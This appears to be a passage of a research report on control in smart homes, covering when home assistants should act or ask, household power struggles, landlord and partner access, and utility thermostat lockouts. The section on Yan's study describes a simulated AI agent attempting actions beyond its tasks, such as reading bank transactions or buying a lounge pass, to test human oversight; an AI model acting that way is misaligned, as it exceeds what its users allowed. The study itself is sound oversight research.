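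Scheduled automations were much harder. If a resident asks for the hallway lights to come on at a certain brightness whenever there is movement in particular rooms, the assistant must get both the trigger and the action right. An error in a schedule also repeats. If Gemini 3.1 Pro sets up a nightly lamp routine with a 36% chance of a mistake, and each wrong night costs the resident 20 cents, the expected loss over 30 nights is $2.16. A 10-cent question on the first evening ("Every night at ten, or only on weekdays?") is well worth asking. Under the act-or-ask rule, an assistant can turn on a lamp without asking but should confirm a schedule for the same lamp.

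Assistants can also ask too much. Jin and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks from the SAGE project, using an older model, GPT-4o-mini. In one task, a resident asks the assistant to turn on "the lamp" in a bedroom with two. If one is already on, the assistant should turn on the other without asking, and if both are off, it should ask which one she means. SAGE completed 42.86% of the clear tasks without a needless question, while Jin and colleagues' system completed 71.43%. On tasks that required a question, both systems asked correctly 75% of the time. The new system did better on the clear tasks because it checked the state of the home before deciding whether anything was unclear. With only 50 tasks, the percentages are rough, and a 25% failure rate on the unclear ones would be too high for locks.

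An assistant that acts unprompted must first notice that something is wrong. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 records of normal and abnormal homes. Some records were snapshots of 62 devices, which might show a heater and an air conditioner working against each other or a door unlocked while the resident was away. Others were sequences of events, such as a tap left running for a long time or a humidifier running while the humidity fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 66.1% of the snapshot problems and 57.8% of those that depended on earlier events. Models that spotted a problem often misidentified its cause. The researchers created the abnormal cases by editing normal records, so real faults may be easier or harder to recognise. But with error rates like these, an assistant that suspects a fault should usually alert somebody instead of shutting a device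 down.

Reviewers' experience with commercial products supports the same conclusion. A Consumer Reports writer who had used Alexa+ at home for some time found it a big step forward for controlling a smart home but "far from perfect", with occasional strange glitches.

### When waiting is dangerous

During a fire or gas leak, waiting for a resident to answer a question may do more harm than a mistaken action. In *The House That Saves Me?*, Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025) tested this in a small experimental house at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The 48 participants, mostly students, sorted coloured cubes while the house issued simulated warnings of a gas leak, intense heat, a power outage and dry plant soil.

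The house gave a third of the participants advice to carry out themselves. It announced to another third what it would do and waited 30 seconds for them to cancel. For the rest, it acted immediately and let them stop or undo the action. After trying one version, participants said they wanted more automation in dangerous situations than in daily life. Their median preference was 6 on a 7-point scale, but 37 of the 48 did not want a completely autonomous house, even in an emergency.

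During the gas leak, participants felt more in control when the house closed the windows at once than when it counted down first. During the heat warning, they felt more in control with the countdown. Many disagreed with the house's response to the heat, which was to open the doors and windows. Some interviewees in a follow-up study thought this would let in more hot air, and one worried about burglars. People seem to feel in control of an instant action if they would have chosen it themselves, but an assistant cannot know that for certain in advance.

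The follow-up study asked 16 people how long a house should wait before acting if nobody cancels.

| Suspected problem | Action | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Close the windows | 7.5 seconds |
| Fire | Turn on the sprinklers | 2 minutes |
| Poor air quality | Turn on the air conditioning | 1 minute |
| Poor air quality | Buy a new air filter | 24 hours |

These answers broadly fit the act-or-ask rule if the downsides of asking include the harm a delay can do. Closing a window is urgent and easy to reverse. A sprinkler triggered by mistake can ruin a room, and some participants wanted to wait up to 15 minutes before using one, even in a suspected fire. Buying an air filter is not urgent, and many participants would never let the house do it without their consent.

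With a countdown, the house takes silence as permission to act. Silence is usually weak evidence of consent, but one participant pointed out that in a fire, a resident may be silent because she is unconscious. Eight of the 16 participants preferred a countdown, five wanted the house to wait for a yes, and three could not choose. A parent among them wondered what would happen if their seven-year-old son were the one giving consent.

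### Whose program is running

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 young adults at an American university about household robots. Participants watched a video of a robot, read descriptions of four ways to run it, and rated on a five-point scale how much control they would feel with each. The estimated rating was 3.4 for a robot that the user drove by remote control, 2.5 for one that acted alone after the user had taught it, 1.5 for one that followed its manufacturer's program, and about the same for one that a hired operator controlled remotely. Having somebody else in charge reduced the sense of control more than the robot's autonomy did.

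Participants' preferences also depended on the task. For watering plants or fetching the mail, most favoured a robot that acted alone, whether or not they had taught it. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or bringing medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to operate the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. The study had only 21 participants, 18 of them women, and none operated a robot. Still, the results suggest that a home assistant might act more freely without making residents feel powerless if it followed rules they had written.

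*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested that idea in August 2026 with a simulated personal assistant. The 113 American participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised the assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

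One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions in advance into those that could run without the participant's approval and those that needed it. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people with their own rules were the least protected. They blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action and 54% in the group with the model. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points with the group that reviewed every action and 14.5 points with the model group, but the 14.5-point gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

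The main reason was that the rules left most decisions to the participants. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then said yes when the assistant asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that the assistant took. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Everyone in this group who was asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it, though it was not part of the task. Others are harder to defend. In 56 cases, a participant's rules led the assistant to ask about an action that the participant had said "never" to before the session. Participants approved 24 of these.

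They also felt as much in control as the other groups. A household might therefore be satisfied with a permissions screen that stops very little.

This experiment involved no home devices and no real money or data, and agreeing to unlock a door may feel more serious than approving a simulated lounge pass. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The model group gives some reason for optimism about selective questions. The model asked participants about all seven excessive actions and let eight necessary ones run without asking. Participants in this group blocked almost as many excessive actions as those who were asked about every action, with 10 questions instead of 18.

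Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient but still asking about new recipients. In a home, such a rule might let the assistant unlock the door for a named relative on weekday afternoons and for nobody else. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown, similar to the one in the Darmstadt house.

### The off-switch game

The act-or-ask rule assumes that the resident's answer is correct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) presents a small mathematical model that shows why letting a person decide is valuable in that case, and how the value declines when people make mistakes.

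In the model, a machine is considering an action worth an amount u to a person. The person knows u, which may be negative, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is E[u], the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. It can also announce the action and let the person stop it. A person who makes no mistakes will stop the action if u is negative and allow it otherwise, which gives an expected value of E[max(u, 0)]. This is never lower than E[u] or zero, because it keeps the positive values of u and replaces the negative ones with zero. A machine designed to serve the person's preferences therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working as long as it is uncertain about them, but the switch adds nothing if it is certain.

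Suppose an assistant could close the blinds on a hot afternoon. It estimates a 60% chance that the resident would value this at $2 and a 40% chance that she would pay $2 to avoid it, perhaps because she is watching her children outside. Closing them at once is worth 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $2, or $0.40. Letting her decide is worth 0.6 × $2, or $1.20, because she would say no if she wanted them open.

Now suppose she gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, whichever answer is right. Letting her decide is then worth $0.80, still more than acting is worth. But if the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the blinds closed, acting is worth $1.60 and letting her decide only $1.40. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, her decision helps only if she makes fewer mistakes than the assistant. An assistant that overestimates its own accuracy or underestimates hers would wrongly ignore her.

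Wrongly unlocking the front door can lose much more than correctly unlocking it gains, so asking the resident can be worthwhile even if her answers are unreliable. Suppose that a correct unlocking is worth $1 to her, a wrong one costs $100 on average, and the assistant is wrong 1% of the time. Unlocking without asking then loses one cent on average. Suppose also that she is as fallible as the people in Yan's experiment who reviewed every action, and approves 94% of the unlockings she wants and 40% of those she doesn't. Asking her is then worth about 53 cents on average, or 43 cents after subtracting 10 cents for the interruption. If she became so used to the question that she approved more than about 83% of the unwanted unlockings, asking would lose money on average, and the assistant should leave the door locked until she opened it herself.

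## Who in the household loses control, and who takes it back?

Residents often overrule the software that runs their heating. The clearest evidence comes from two field experiments in California, reported in the working paper *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024).

### Overriding the schedule

The researchers signed up 1,385 households at places such as malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. Participants had to own their home and have central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. The researchers offered about half of the households, chosen at random, a free Honeywell thermostat that they could program for each day of the week and adjust from a phone. Professionals installed it in 73% of those homes, and the analysis accounted for the rest, where residents had declined it or had incompatible equipment.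 The other households kept their old thermostats. The data covered 18 months of electricity and gas use.

The smart thermostat lowered electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and raised gas use by an estimated 1.70%, but neither effect was statistically significant. Engineers had estimated that homes like these would save 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. The gas result is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving. The electricity result has a margin of error of nearly 4% either way, so a saving of 1.3% remains possible.

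Logs from 372 homes show that most households scheduled their first temperature on the day the thermostat was installed. Their typical settings were in line with the US Department of Energy's energy-saving advice of 68 °F (20 °C) for heating and 78 °F (26 °C) for cooling. But households also overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer, even though the app showed them how their settings compared with those of similar households. If an override saved energy, the thermostat offered to make it permanent.

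Some overrides were probably planned. A few households scheduled about 55 °F (13 °C) in the morning, which effectively turned the heating off, and then turned it up by hand at a different time each afternoon. This makes sense if people leave at a fixed hour but don't know when they'll be home.

Brandon and colleagues conclude that the engineers' predictions failed partly because they assumed residents would stick to efficient settings. In the Northern California experiment, households that scheduled more temperatures than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group, while the 10% of households with the most overrides used about 32% more. This does not prove that overrides cancelled the savings, because people who schedule carefully may also be thrifty in other ways. Some engineering studies also assume that people with ordinary thermostats hold one temperature all day. If the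 control households already turned the heating down at night, such studies would overstate the possible saving.

The paper likens these residents to patients who don't take their medicine as prescribed. That comparison is useful to an official deciding whether to subsidise thermostats, but the overrides also show that the residents were still in charge. They let the software handle the routine and overruled it when they wanted a different temperature. This is good evidence against the broad claim that automating a home takes away its occupants' agency. It applies best to people like the volunteers, who owned their homes, wrote their own schedules and could override them at any time. An electricity company's lockout would prevent such overrides.

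The researchers could not see who in each home had changed the thermostat. An override might come from a parent adjusting his own schedule or from a teenager undoing it. The people living alone in Kane and Sharma's study made roughly half as many manual changes a day as the Californian households. The thermostats and samples differ too much for a firm comparison, but some of the Californian overrides may well have been family members overruling one another.

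### Pilots and passengers

Some researchers use the term "pilot user" for the person who installs a smart home system and chooses its settings, and "passenger users" for those who live with these choices and know less about the controls or have less access to them. In *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the terms from an earlier study by Koshy and colleagues and describe how the roles divide in families. They visited 21 homes in Taiwan and spoke to 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12.

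Among the families studied, fathers more often configured the technology, and mothers more often adjusted it as circumstances changed. Children negotiated and resisted, but had the least access. A schedule that turns off the air conditioning at 2 am saves energy, but if a child is still awake in the heat, somebody has to get up and change it. The person who set the schedule may never learn how often this happens. Only two of the families had both parents in the study, so the comparison is mostly between mothers and fathers from different homes.

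The person who runs a smart home system is sometimes a woman, as in two of the four Loughborough trial homes that Hargreaves and colleagues studied closely. The researchers interviewed the residents before installation and again within two months of it.

| Household | In charge beforehand | Ran the smart system | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Jane | John, for home technology | John | Jane asks John to make changes |
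| Henry and Louise | Louise, for the heating | Henry | They argued and went back to manual control |
| Lucy, Keith and two children | Lucy, for the household | Lucy | Keith might need her help to change a setting |
| Ingrid, David and two children | Ingrid, for the heating | Ingrid | She checks the temperatures on her phone every day |

In three of the homes, the system gave more control to the person who already had it. John, the engineer whose visiting daughter left him a note asking for heat, did take his wife Jane's wishes into account. One of the first three schedules he created was for the heated towel rails, because she liked warm towels in the morning. But she could no longer run the heating herself. "If anything happened to John I would be in deep trouble," she told the researchers.

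In the fourth home, Louise had always run the heating, and said that her husband, Henry, didn't know how to use it. Henry was at home when the researchers installed the new system, and he helped them group the radiators into zones, putting both living-room radiators in the same one. When Louise felt too hot and turned one of them down, it did not respond as it used to, because the software kept the two synchronised. At other times she was cold and wanted to turn the heating up at once, while Henry wanted to change one setting a day and see what happened. After arguing about it, the couple had the living room split into two zones and then largely stopped using the software, which gave Louise back the control she had lost for weeks.

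The study covered only four homes, too few to show how often each outcome occurs, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. Still, they usefully suggest that conflict is more likely if the person who configures the system is not the person who already manages that part of the home.

Even the people who run a home's smart devices have to recover control when those devices fail. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 people who owned at least four smart devices and interviewed eight of them. These owners could use the buttons on a device, its maker's app, or a hub such as Google Home or Alexa, which controls devices from many brands. People with more devices relied more on hubs. When a hub stopped working or could not do what they wanted, they turned to the maker's app and then to the device itself. About two-thirds had experienced at least one failure.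 Half said they restarted the device when something went wrong, while 12% contacted technical support. One man checked the app to make sure his heating had come on "rather than just trust it".

To move between controls like this, a user needs a login for each app and has to know which one contains the setting. A passenger may have only the wall switch. One interviewee said his wife could not change the routines he had created in device maker Tapo's app because they belonged to his account alone. Zaidi and colleagues interviewed only one person in each home, so they could not ask the wife how much this mattered.

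Being the person who runs the smart home can also be a burden. *The 3Ps* (Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues, 2018) describes a systems architect in Sydney who spent up to 12 hours a week on his home's automation. "When it doesn't work, it's me," he said. He thought residents should still be able to operate everything by hand, as they could 20 years earlier.

A person's control over smart home devices can depend on whose home they are in. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), domestic workers in the United Kingdom said they could generally decide which devices to install and whom to record in their own homes, but not in their employers' homes. Some drew on their experience at work when they set up their own devices, and one took care to protect the neighbours' privacy.

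### When the landlord holds the account

A tenant may lose control to someone who does not live in the home. In a survey for *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024), 52.3% of participants said they had received no details about the devices their landlord provided. Another 22.1% received some practical information, such as the WiFi password or how to use the smart thermostat. These instructions help a tenant turn up the heating, but they don't cover what the thermostat records or who else can change its settings.

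The account holder for a smart lock can also decide who gets in. In *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), most of the participants, young women living alone in China, liked smart home devices and described them as a substitute for the protection of family members or roommates. But several who rented a room in a shared flat said that a landlord, a roommate or the rental platform held the main account for the smart lock. The account holder could see when people came and went, and could create new passcodes. The lock made these women feel safer from strangers, but they had to rely on the account holder not to misuse it.

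The physical keys that tenants won in the 2019 New York settlement let them enter their homes without a phone or an account, which matters most to people who don't own a smartphone or whose battery is flat. But tenants still can't use the keys to inspect the lock's records or stop the landlord from giving somebody else a code. The settlement binds only the people who signed it, so tenants elsewhere need a law or a lease term to get the same choice.

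People disagree about how far a landlord's property rights should extend. *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) reports on interviews about fictional uses of home cameras, including a product called the Extreme Lease Enforcer. One interviewee recognised that tenants might object, but said the home was the landlord's property. A former landlord who now rented said the product "crosses the line" and pointed out that landlords often ignore minor breaches of a lease if the tenant causes no trouble. Software that reports every breach would take away this leeway without any change to the lease.

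### Older and disabled residents

For some people, automation restores control they have had to hand to others. Strengers and colleagues interviewed Rachel, a disabled woman who relied on carers to operate her main lights, heating and curtains. She wanted to automate these tasks and thought technology could do most of her carers' work. Smart kitchen appliances would also let her decide what to eat and when. More automation would have made her more independent, provided that she controlled it, but her income was limited and even minor modifications to her rented flat required permission.

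Devices that monitor older people often serve a relative as well as the resident. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studied one older woman and her son, who lived elsewhere. For three months, a large language model turned data from her watch and home sensors into a daily summary of her activities, which both received. She had said in advance that she was willing to share anything in the summaries.

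She later found that an accurate summary could still misrepresent her, because the sensors recorded some parts of her life much better than others. A summary might say that she had "remained mostly sedentary" and describe her moving around the kitchen, but barely mention that she had walked the dog. She worried that her son would think she never went out. She also feared that her heart-rate readings would alarm him, though he was not concerned about them. They rarely discussed such things, so she often could not tell what he made of the reports.

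Both kept using the summaries, with engagement rates of 95.6% for the mother and 90% for the son. But the mother was not happy with how the summaries portrayed her. The researchers learned this by speaking to both of them regularly, and they revised the summaries in response. A company that saw only the engagement rates might miss such a problem, and its customers might have nobody to ask for a change. A trial with one family cannot show how common these worries are, and the 14 interviews that preceded it included only two older adults.

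Dementia makes it harder to establish whether someone has agreed to monitoring. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026), a review of the research, points out that people often treat wearing a sensor as consent. But someone with dementia may not understand what the sensor is for. Sensors in the walls or furniture don't have to be worn, so they can collect data without the person's agreement or knowledge. The review also describes more respectful uses, such as giving older people information about their own health, or using subtle cues in the home to help them act for themselves instead of alerting a carer.

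In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), carers wanted to control an AI agent that would support an older adult, because they felt ultimately responsible for that person. Most of the older adults with memory impairment wanted the agent to work openly and take an active part in health decisions. One 69-year-old man imagined the family settling its differences in private before meeting again to give the agent one set of instructions. His plan would give him a say while he could still express his wishes. The family would also have to decide who could change the instructions later, when he might no longer be able to object.

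### Control by an abusive partner

Smart locks and cameras are sold as protection against outsiders, but a device that lets one resident watch or operate the home from a distance also gives that person power over the others, which an abusive partner can misuse. *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* (Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019), a study of 31 Australian households, names "internal threats to household protection" as one of three main challenges for designers.

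The same action can be harmless in one relationship and threatening in another. A woman in the Australian study said her husband, while travelling abroad, had turned off all the lights at home "just for the fun of it". Everyone in the family could control the lights by phone, so she could turn them back on. The device's records might have looked the same if a partner had done this to frighten her, or had been the only person with access. Software that checks only whether a command came from an authorised user cannot distinguish between these situations.

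*Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* cites earlier research in which victims of abuse worried about shared accounts and remote access. The study itself examined Reddit posts about devices in shared homes. Some people wanted to control a device so that they could control what others in the home did. Others wanted to know whether a housemate's devices were spying on them. The posts cannot show how common such wishes and fears are, or how many of the writers were couples.

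Designers can reduce the danger by letting each adult see who has access to the home and remove their own data without the account holder's approval. They also need to consider what happens when somebody uses these features, because an automatic message telling the account holder that a partner has disconnected her phone could put that partner at risk just as she is preparing to leave.

### Would shared accounts solve the problem?

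Giving these people their own logins would be enough in some cases. If the Tapo app let two people edit the same routine, the interviewee's wife could change it. Zaidi and colleagues recommend that hubs treat routines as shared property by default, with roles for different members of the household and a history of changes. *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) cites research suggesting that shared access, notifications and clear explanations can involve more of the household. It also cites evidence that the people who choose and install devices often keep the authority to administer and repair them, which leads to both cooperation and tension.

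A login is of little use to a resident who doesn't know how to use the system. Keith, in the third Loughborough home, was a programmer, but he worked away for most of the week while Lucy learned the system. He said he would find it "very difficult to make a start" on changing the set-up. Jane might have had the same trouble even with her own password. Both would have needed practice, or controls simple enough to use without it.

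Account holders also keep control over the access they give guests. A landlord can usually withdraw a tenant's limited access to a lock, and an employer can do the same to a cleaner. *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) studied only people who owned, configured or administered their devices. It acknowledges that controls designed for these users may not protect others who lack the access or authority to change the settings. A right to control the lock for the length of the lease would protect a tenant better than a guest login.

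In an abusive relationship, a shared account can make matters worse because it may let each person see what the other does. A victim may need a separate account and a way to take over the devices in her home without the abuser's cooperation. These needs conflict with those of a couple who want to edit every routine together, so one default cannot suit both households.

Equal access cannot settle a disagreement either. With a login each, Henry and Louise could have spent the evening reversing each other's settings. Splitting the living room into two zones was more useful because it let them adjust one radiator without changing the other. A control in the room also works for a visitor or carer who has no account. But the person who turns the dial may not be the one who pays the bill. Ingrid often found that the temperature in her children's rooms had risen, and suspected the children had been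 adjusting the radiators.

Lucy and Keith refused to give their children access to the online system, in case the children played with it while away from home. As a compromise, they got an extra radiator valve so that their older son could set the temperature in his own room by hand.

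## What can an electricity company change inside a home?

An electricity company can raise the temperature in a customer's home on a hot afternoon if somebody has enrolled the thermostat in a demand response programme. Residents can usually turn it back down, but some programmes let the company block that change. In Germany, Australia and Britain, companies also have powers over certain household equipment whether or not the household signed up.

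### How a demand response event works

Electricity supply and demand must match at every moment. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, lists what can upset the balance: a power station fails, the wind drops, a storm damages a line, or a heatwave drives up the use of air conditioning. When a company expects to run short, it can start up costly power stations that sit idle most of the year, or it can cut demand. If neither is enough, it may have to impose rolling blackouts, cutting off one area after another for a short time to prevent a larger failure.

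To cut demand, the electricity company first notifies whoever controls the thermostats. For Nest thermostats, that is Google, whose servers then send each thermostat a new target temperature, according to Google's customer agreement. To reach several brands at once, the electricity company may use an aggregator, a firm that connects thousands of devices to one control system.

Through its AC Rewards programme, the American company Xcel Energy adjusts the thermostats in customers' homes. In the summer of 2020, it called 15 events in Colorado, each lasting four or six hours on a weekday between 2 and 8 pm. For two hours before each event, the thermostats cooled the homes more than usual. They then raised the setpoint by 4 °F (about 2 °C). These details come from an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse, which accompanies Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022).

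If a resident normally keeps the house at 74 °F, the software might cool it to 72 °F before the event and then raise the setpoint to 78 °F. The air conditioner stays off until the house reaches 78 °F, then runs just enough to hold that temperature. The grid therefore gets most of its relief early in the event, and a badly insulated house gives less relief because it warms up sooner. Xcel can also switch the air conditioner off and on, for example every 15 minutes, in which case the weather and the building determine how warm the house gets.

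In an ordinary event, a resident who feels too warm can turn the thermostat down, which ends the event for that home. In a lockout, the resident cannot change the setting. The payment does not depend on how much electricity the home saves. Colorado customers get a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year for staying.

### The Colorado lockout of August 2022

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, temperatures around Denver rose above 90 °F (32 °C). Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt (MW) unit and Colorado's largest coal-fired generator, was temporarily out of service (Colorado Public Radio, 2022). Xcel declared an energy emergency and locked the thermostats of customers in its Colorado programme for the first time since the programme began six years earlier. About 22,000 customers lost control of their thermostats for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy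 emergency'*. That was nearly everyone in the programme, which had 22,190 participants among Xcel's 1.5 million Colorado customers, according to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*.

Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in the suburb of Arvada, but the thermostat showed a message about an energy emergency and stayed at 78 or 79 °F. He had overridden such messages before and did not know that Xcel could stop him. Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). Raising the setpoint by four degrees would not normally let a home get that hot, because the air conditioner should start again well before then. Those homes may have had weak air conditioners or high setpoints to begin with.

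Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lockout to Denver7. "It's a voluntary program," he said, and customers had agreed to give up some control in return for the payments. He said the discomfort was brief and helped everybody. Talarico replied that an emergency meant a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire, and that he had not signed up to lose this much control.

Some customers said they had never joined. Thomas Nunley told Denver7 that he had never enrolled or received a payment, and that Xcel still had not called him back more than a week after he complained. Lisa Bledsoe paid $99 for a repair visit when her house reached 80 °F, but the technician found nothing wrong. She was not in AC Rewards, but about ten years earlier she had joined another Xcel programme that switches air conditioners off and on.

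Xcel's defence is reasonable for a customer who knew about the emergency clause and took the money, but weaker for people who live with that customer and for anyone who had forgotten or never understood the terms. In 2020, Guidehouse had already found signs that participants understood the terms poorly. Most new participants expected advance notice by email or through the thermostat's app, but Xcel sent no emails, and few people remembered seeing a notice in the app. Participants generally learned of an event after it had begun, either from the thermostat or because the house got warmer.

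In September 2021, Guidehouse advised Xcel to tell customers why it called events, how often it called them, and how long they lasted. In April 2022, Xcel promised to improve its communications. After the lockout that August, Denver7 asked whether the company would give more notice, and Romine called that "a terrific point".

### What customers agree to

Under Xcel Energy's terms for Minnesota, which it gave to a regulator in 2019, customers can leave "Voluntary Events" at any time but cannot leave "Mandatory Events". The company may call a mandatory event only after a Level 2 alert under the rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. Such an alert means a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. Under this clause, Xcel could not lock a thermostat just to avoid buying expensive power.

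Other clauses limit control in less obvious ways. If customers override too many voluntary events, Xcel may change their terms or remove them from the program. Customers must also reasonably try to restrict other people's access to the thermostat, which is an odd requirement for someone who shares a house. Anyone who accepts a free thermostat and leaves within two years must pay either for the device and its installation or for its removal. In South Dakota, customers who left within 12 months lost their $75 joining credit, according to Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019).

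At the time of the Colorado lockout, Xcel said on its website that rare system emergencies could trigger events that customers could not override, 9NEWS reported. By August 2026, Xcel's enrolment page told customers in Colorado and four other states that they could "opt out of any event, any time", with no exception for emergencies. In a 2024 version of its page for Nest owners in the programme, Google mentioned "critical" events that could happen at any hour, but also said that customers could stop participating by changing the temperature. Xcel may have ended lockouts in Colorado, or it may have kept the exception in its detailed terms and left it out of the advertising.

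A video that circulated in the same month suggests the second possibility. A Colorado woman said that her thermostat was at 79 °F and had displayed a warning that she could not lower it because the regional grid was under stress. According to the post, she had joined Xcel's programme voluntarily, but she thought households with infants or elderly residents should have an easier way to opt out. The Daily Dot, which covered the video in *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026), could not verify the circumstances or her claims. If her account is accurate, Xcel was still locking thermostats while promising new customers "complete control".

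### Why a grid operator wants lockouts

A company that relies on thermostats in an emergency needs to know how much demand they will remove. A simple estimate is

relief = N × k × (1 − q)

where

- N is the number of homes in the programme;
- k is the average reduction per home, in kilowatts (kW);
- q is the share of homes that override.

If 22,000 homes each cut their demand by an illustrative 1 kW, total demand falls by 22 MW if nobody overrides the cut and by 17.6 MW if 20% do. The real reduction per home may be somewhat larger, since a 2021 report by Xcel Energy for Denver listed 4,538 kW of available capacity from 3,412 residential customers, or about 1.33 kW each.

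| Share of homes that override | Relief at 1 kW per home | Relief at 1.33 kW per home |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (lockout) | 22.0 MW | 29.3 MW |
| 20% | 17.6 MW | 23.4 MW |
| 44% | 12.3 MW | 16.4 MW |

The 20% and 44% both come from Guidehouse's surveys of about 200 Colorado customers after events in 2020. On average, 20% said they had opted out, compared with 44% of those who knew an event was happening. If nobody opted out without knowing, fewer than half of the customers had noticed the event. With better notice, the company could therefore lose much of the reduction in demand, though perhaps not as much as the last row suggests, because people who notice an event are probably the ones it bothers most.

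In 2019, South Dakota's regulator asked whether all customers could opt out at once. Xcel Energy replied in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that it could call mandatory events, which customers could not opt out of, if the Midwest's grid operator required them. The thermostats would count as a registered resource, which the grid operator could rely on much as it relies on a power station.

Still, the amounts of power in Colorado were small. At 1 kW per home, the whole programme would have replaced about 3% of Comanche 3's capacity. If 20% of homes would otherwise have overridden the company, stopping them would have secured only 4.4 MW. That matters if the grid is short by roughly that much, but otherwise the company has upset thousands of customers for little benefit.

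Xcel could also have got the same relief without a lockout by enrolling more homes. With 27,500 homes and a 20% override rate, the total is again 22 MW. The additional 5,500 homes would cost $550,000 in joining credits and $137,500 a year after that. Recruiting that many is realistic, since more than 6,300 people joined in the first nine months of 2022, according to Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022). But the override rate might not stay at 20%. Extreme heat both causes shortages and makes people want to turn up the air conditioning, so overrides could be highest when shortages are worst.

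### Heat risk and the risk of a blackout

For most healthy adults, an afternoon at 79 °F is a nuisance. Infants, older people and people with heart or kidney disease cope less well with heat, and some common medicines make it harder for the body to cool itself. A home at 88 °F could be dangerous for these people, especially if nobody is there to notice they are unwell. A thermostat cannot identify who is in the room, and Xcel's Minnesota terms contain no exemption for age or illness.

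On the other hand, a blackout stops the air conditioning, lifts and refrigerators. CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out* points out that planned power cuts also cause real hardship for people who need electricity to manage serious health conditions. Suppose overrides leave the grid 4.4 MW short, and the company makes up the difference by cutting off homes that are using 3 kW each. Nearly 1,500 homes would lose power so that 4,400 others could stay cooler. Some of those 1,500 would also have infants or frail residents, and none would have received the $100.

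This comparison supports a lockout only when a blackout is the likely alternative. The Minnesota clause comes close to that standard, but a Level 2 alert is one stage below the alert that precedes rolling blackouts. Customers can't check how close the grid is to failing, so a company that locks their thermostats should publish the alert and the size of the shortage afterwards.

A lockout also doesn't have to include everyone. If 5% of the 22,000 homes had a medical exemption, the company would lose 1.1 MW, a quarter of what it loses when 20% override. The company could also end the event in any home that gets too hot. In 2021, Guidehouse suggested that Xcel consider a temperature threshold if it did not already have one. Neither measure would help a resident whose air conditioner is too weak to cool the house on a very hot day, but both would keep the lockout from adding to the problem.

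Complaints alone are a poor measure of the harm an event does. When Guidehouse sent a survey on a day without an event, nearly half of the 83 respondents still reported a change in comfort. Most participants seem content with ordinary events, and 90% said they were likely to stay in the programme. But those answers date from 2020, before Xcel had locked anyone out.

Some utilities do not use lockouts. Colorado Springs Utilities asks customers to accept thermostat adjustments in a system emergency but lets them opt out during an event. The City of Mesa, Arizona, lets participants leave any event by adjusting the device. Another Arizona utility, APS, tells customers that they always keep control of their thermostats, according to Roepel's *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat* (2026).

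A week after the Colorado lockout, California relied partly on a public appeal. On 6 September 2022, electricity demand there reached a record 51,426 MW, and the grid operator issued its final alert before rolling blackouts. About an hour after the peak, the state sent an emergency text message, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. It asked residents to turn off non-essential power "if health allows", so people who needed cooling could keep it. California avoided outages. The Public Advocates Office (2022), which represents the state's utility customers, thought early indications suggested the message was important, but also credited new battery storage and called for further study.

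In August 2025, when hot weather again coincided with a power plant outage in Colorado, Xcel publicly urged its customers to use less electricity, according to O'Connor. A public appeal reaches far more than 22,000 homes, but its effect is hard to predict, and people may respond less if the messages come every summer. Researchers have tested other approaches, including automated response in a Canadian experiment and peak pricing in Sacramento.

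### Germany's guaranteed minimum

German households with a new heat pump or home car charger cannot decline remote control. Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act and *Beschluss BK6-22-300*, a decision by the federal regulator (Bundesnetzagentur), let local network operators limit how much power these devices draw when the network is at risk of overload. The rules also cover air conditioning and batteries, and generally apply to equipment that can draw more than 4.2 kW.

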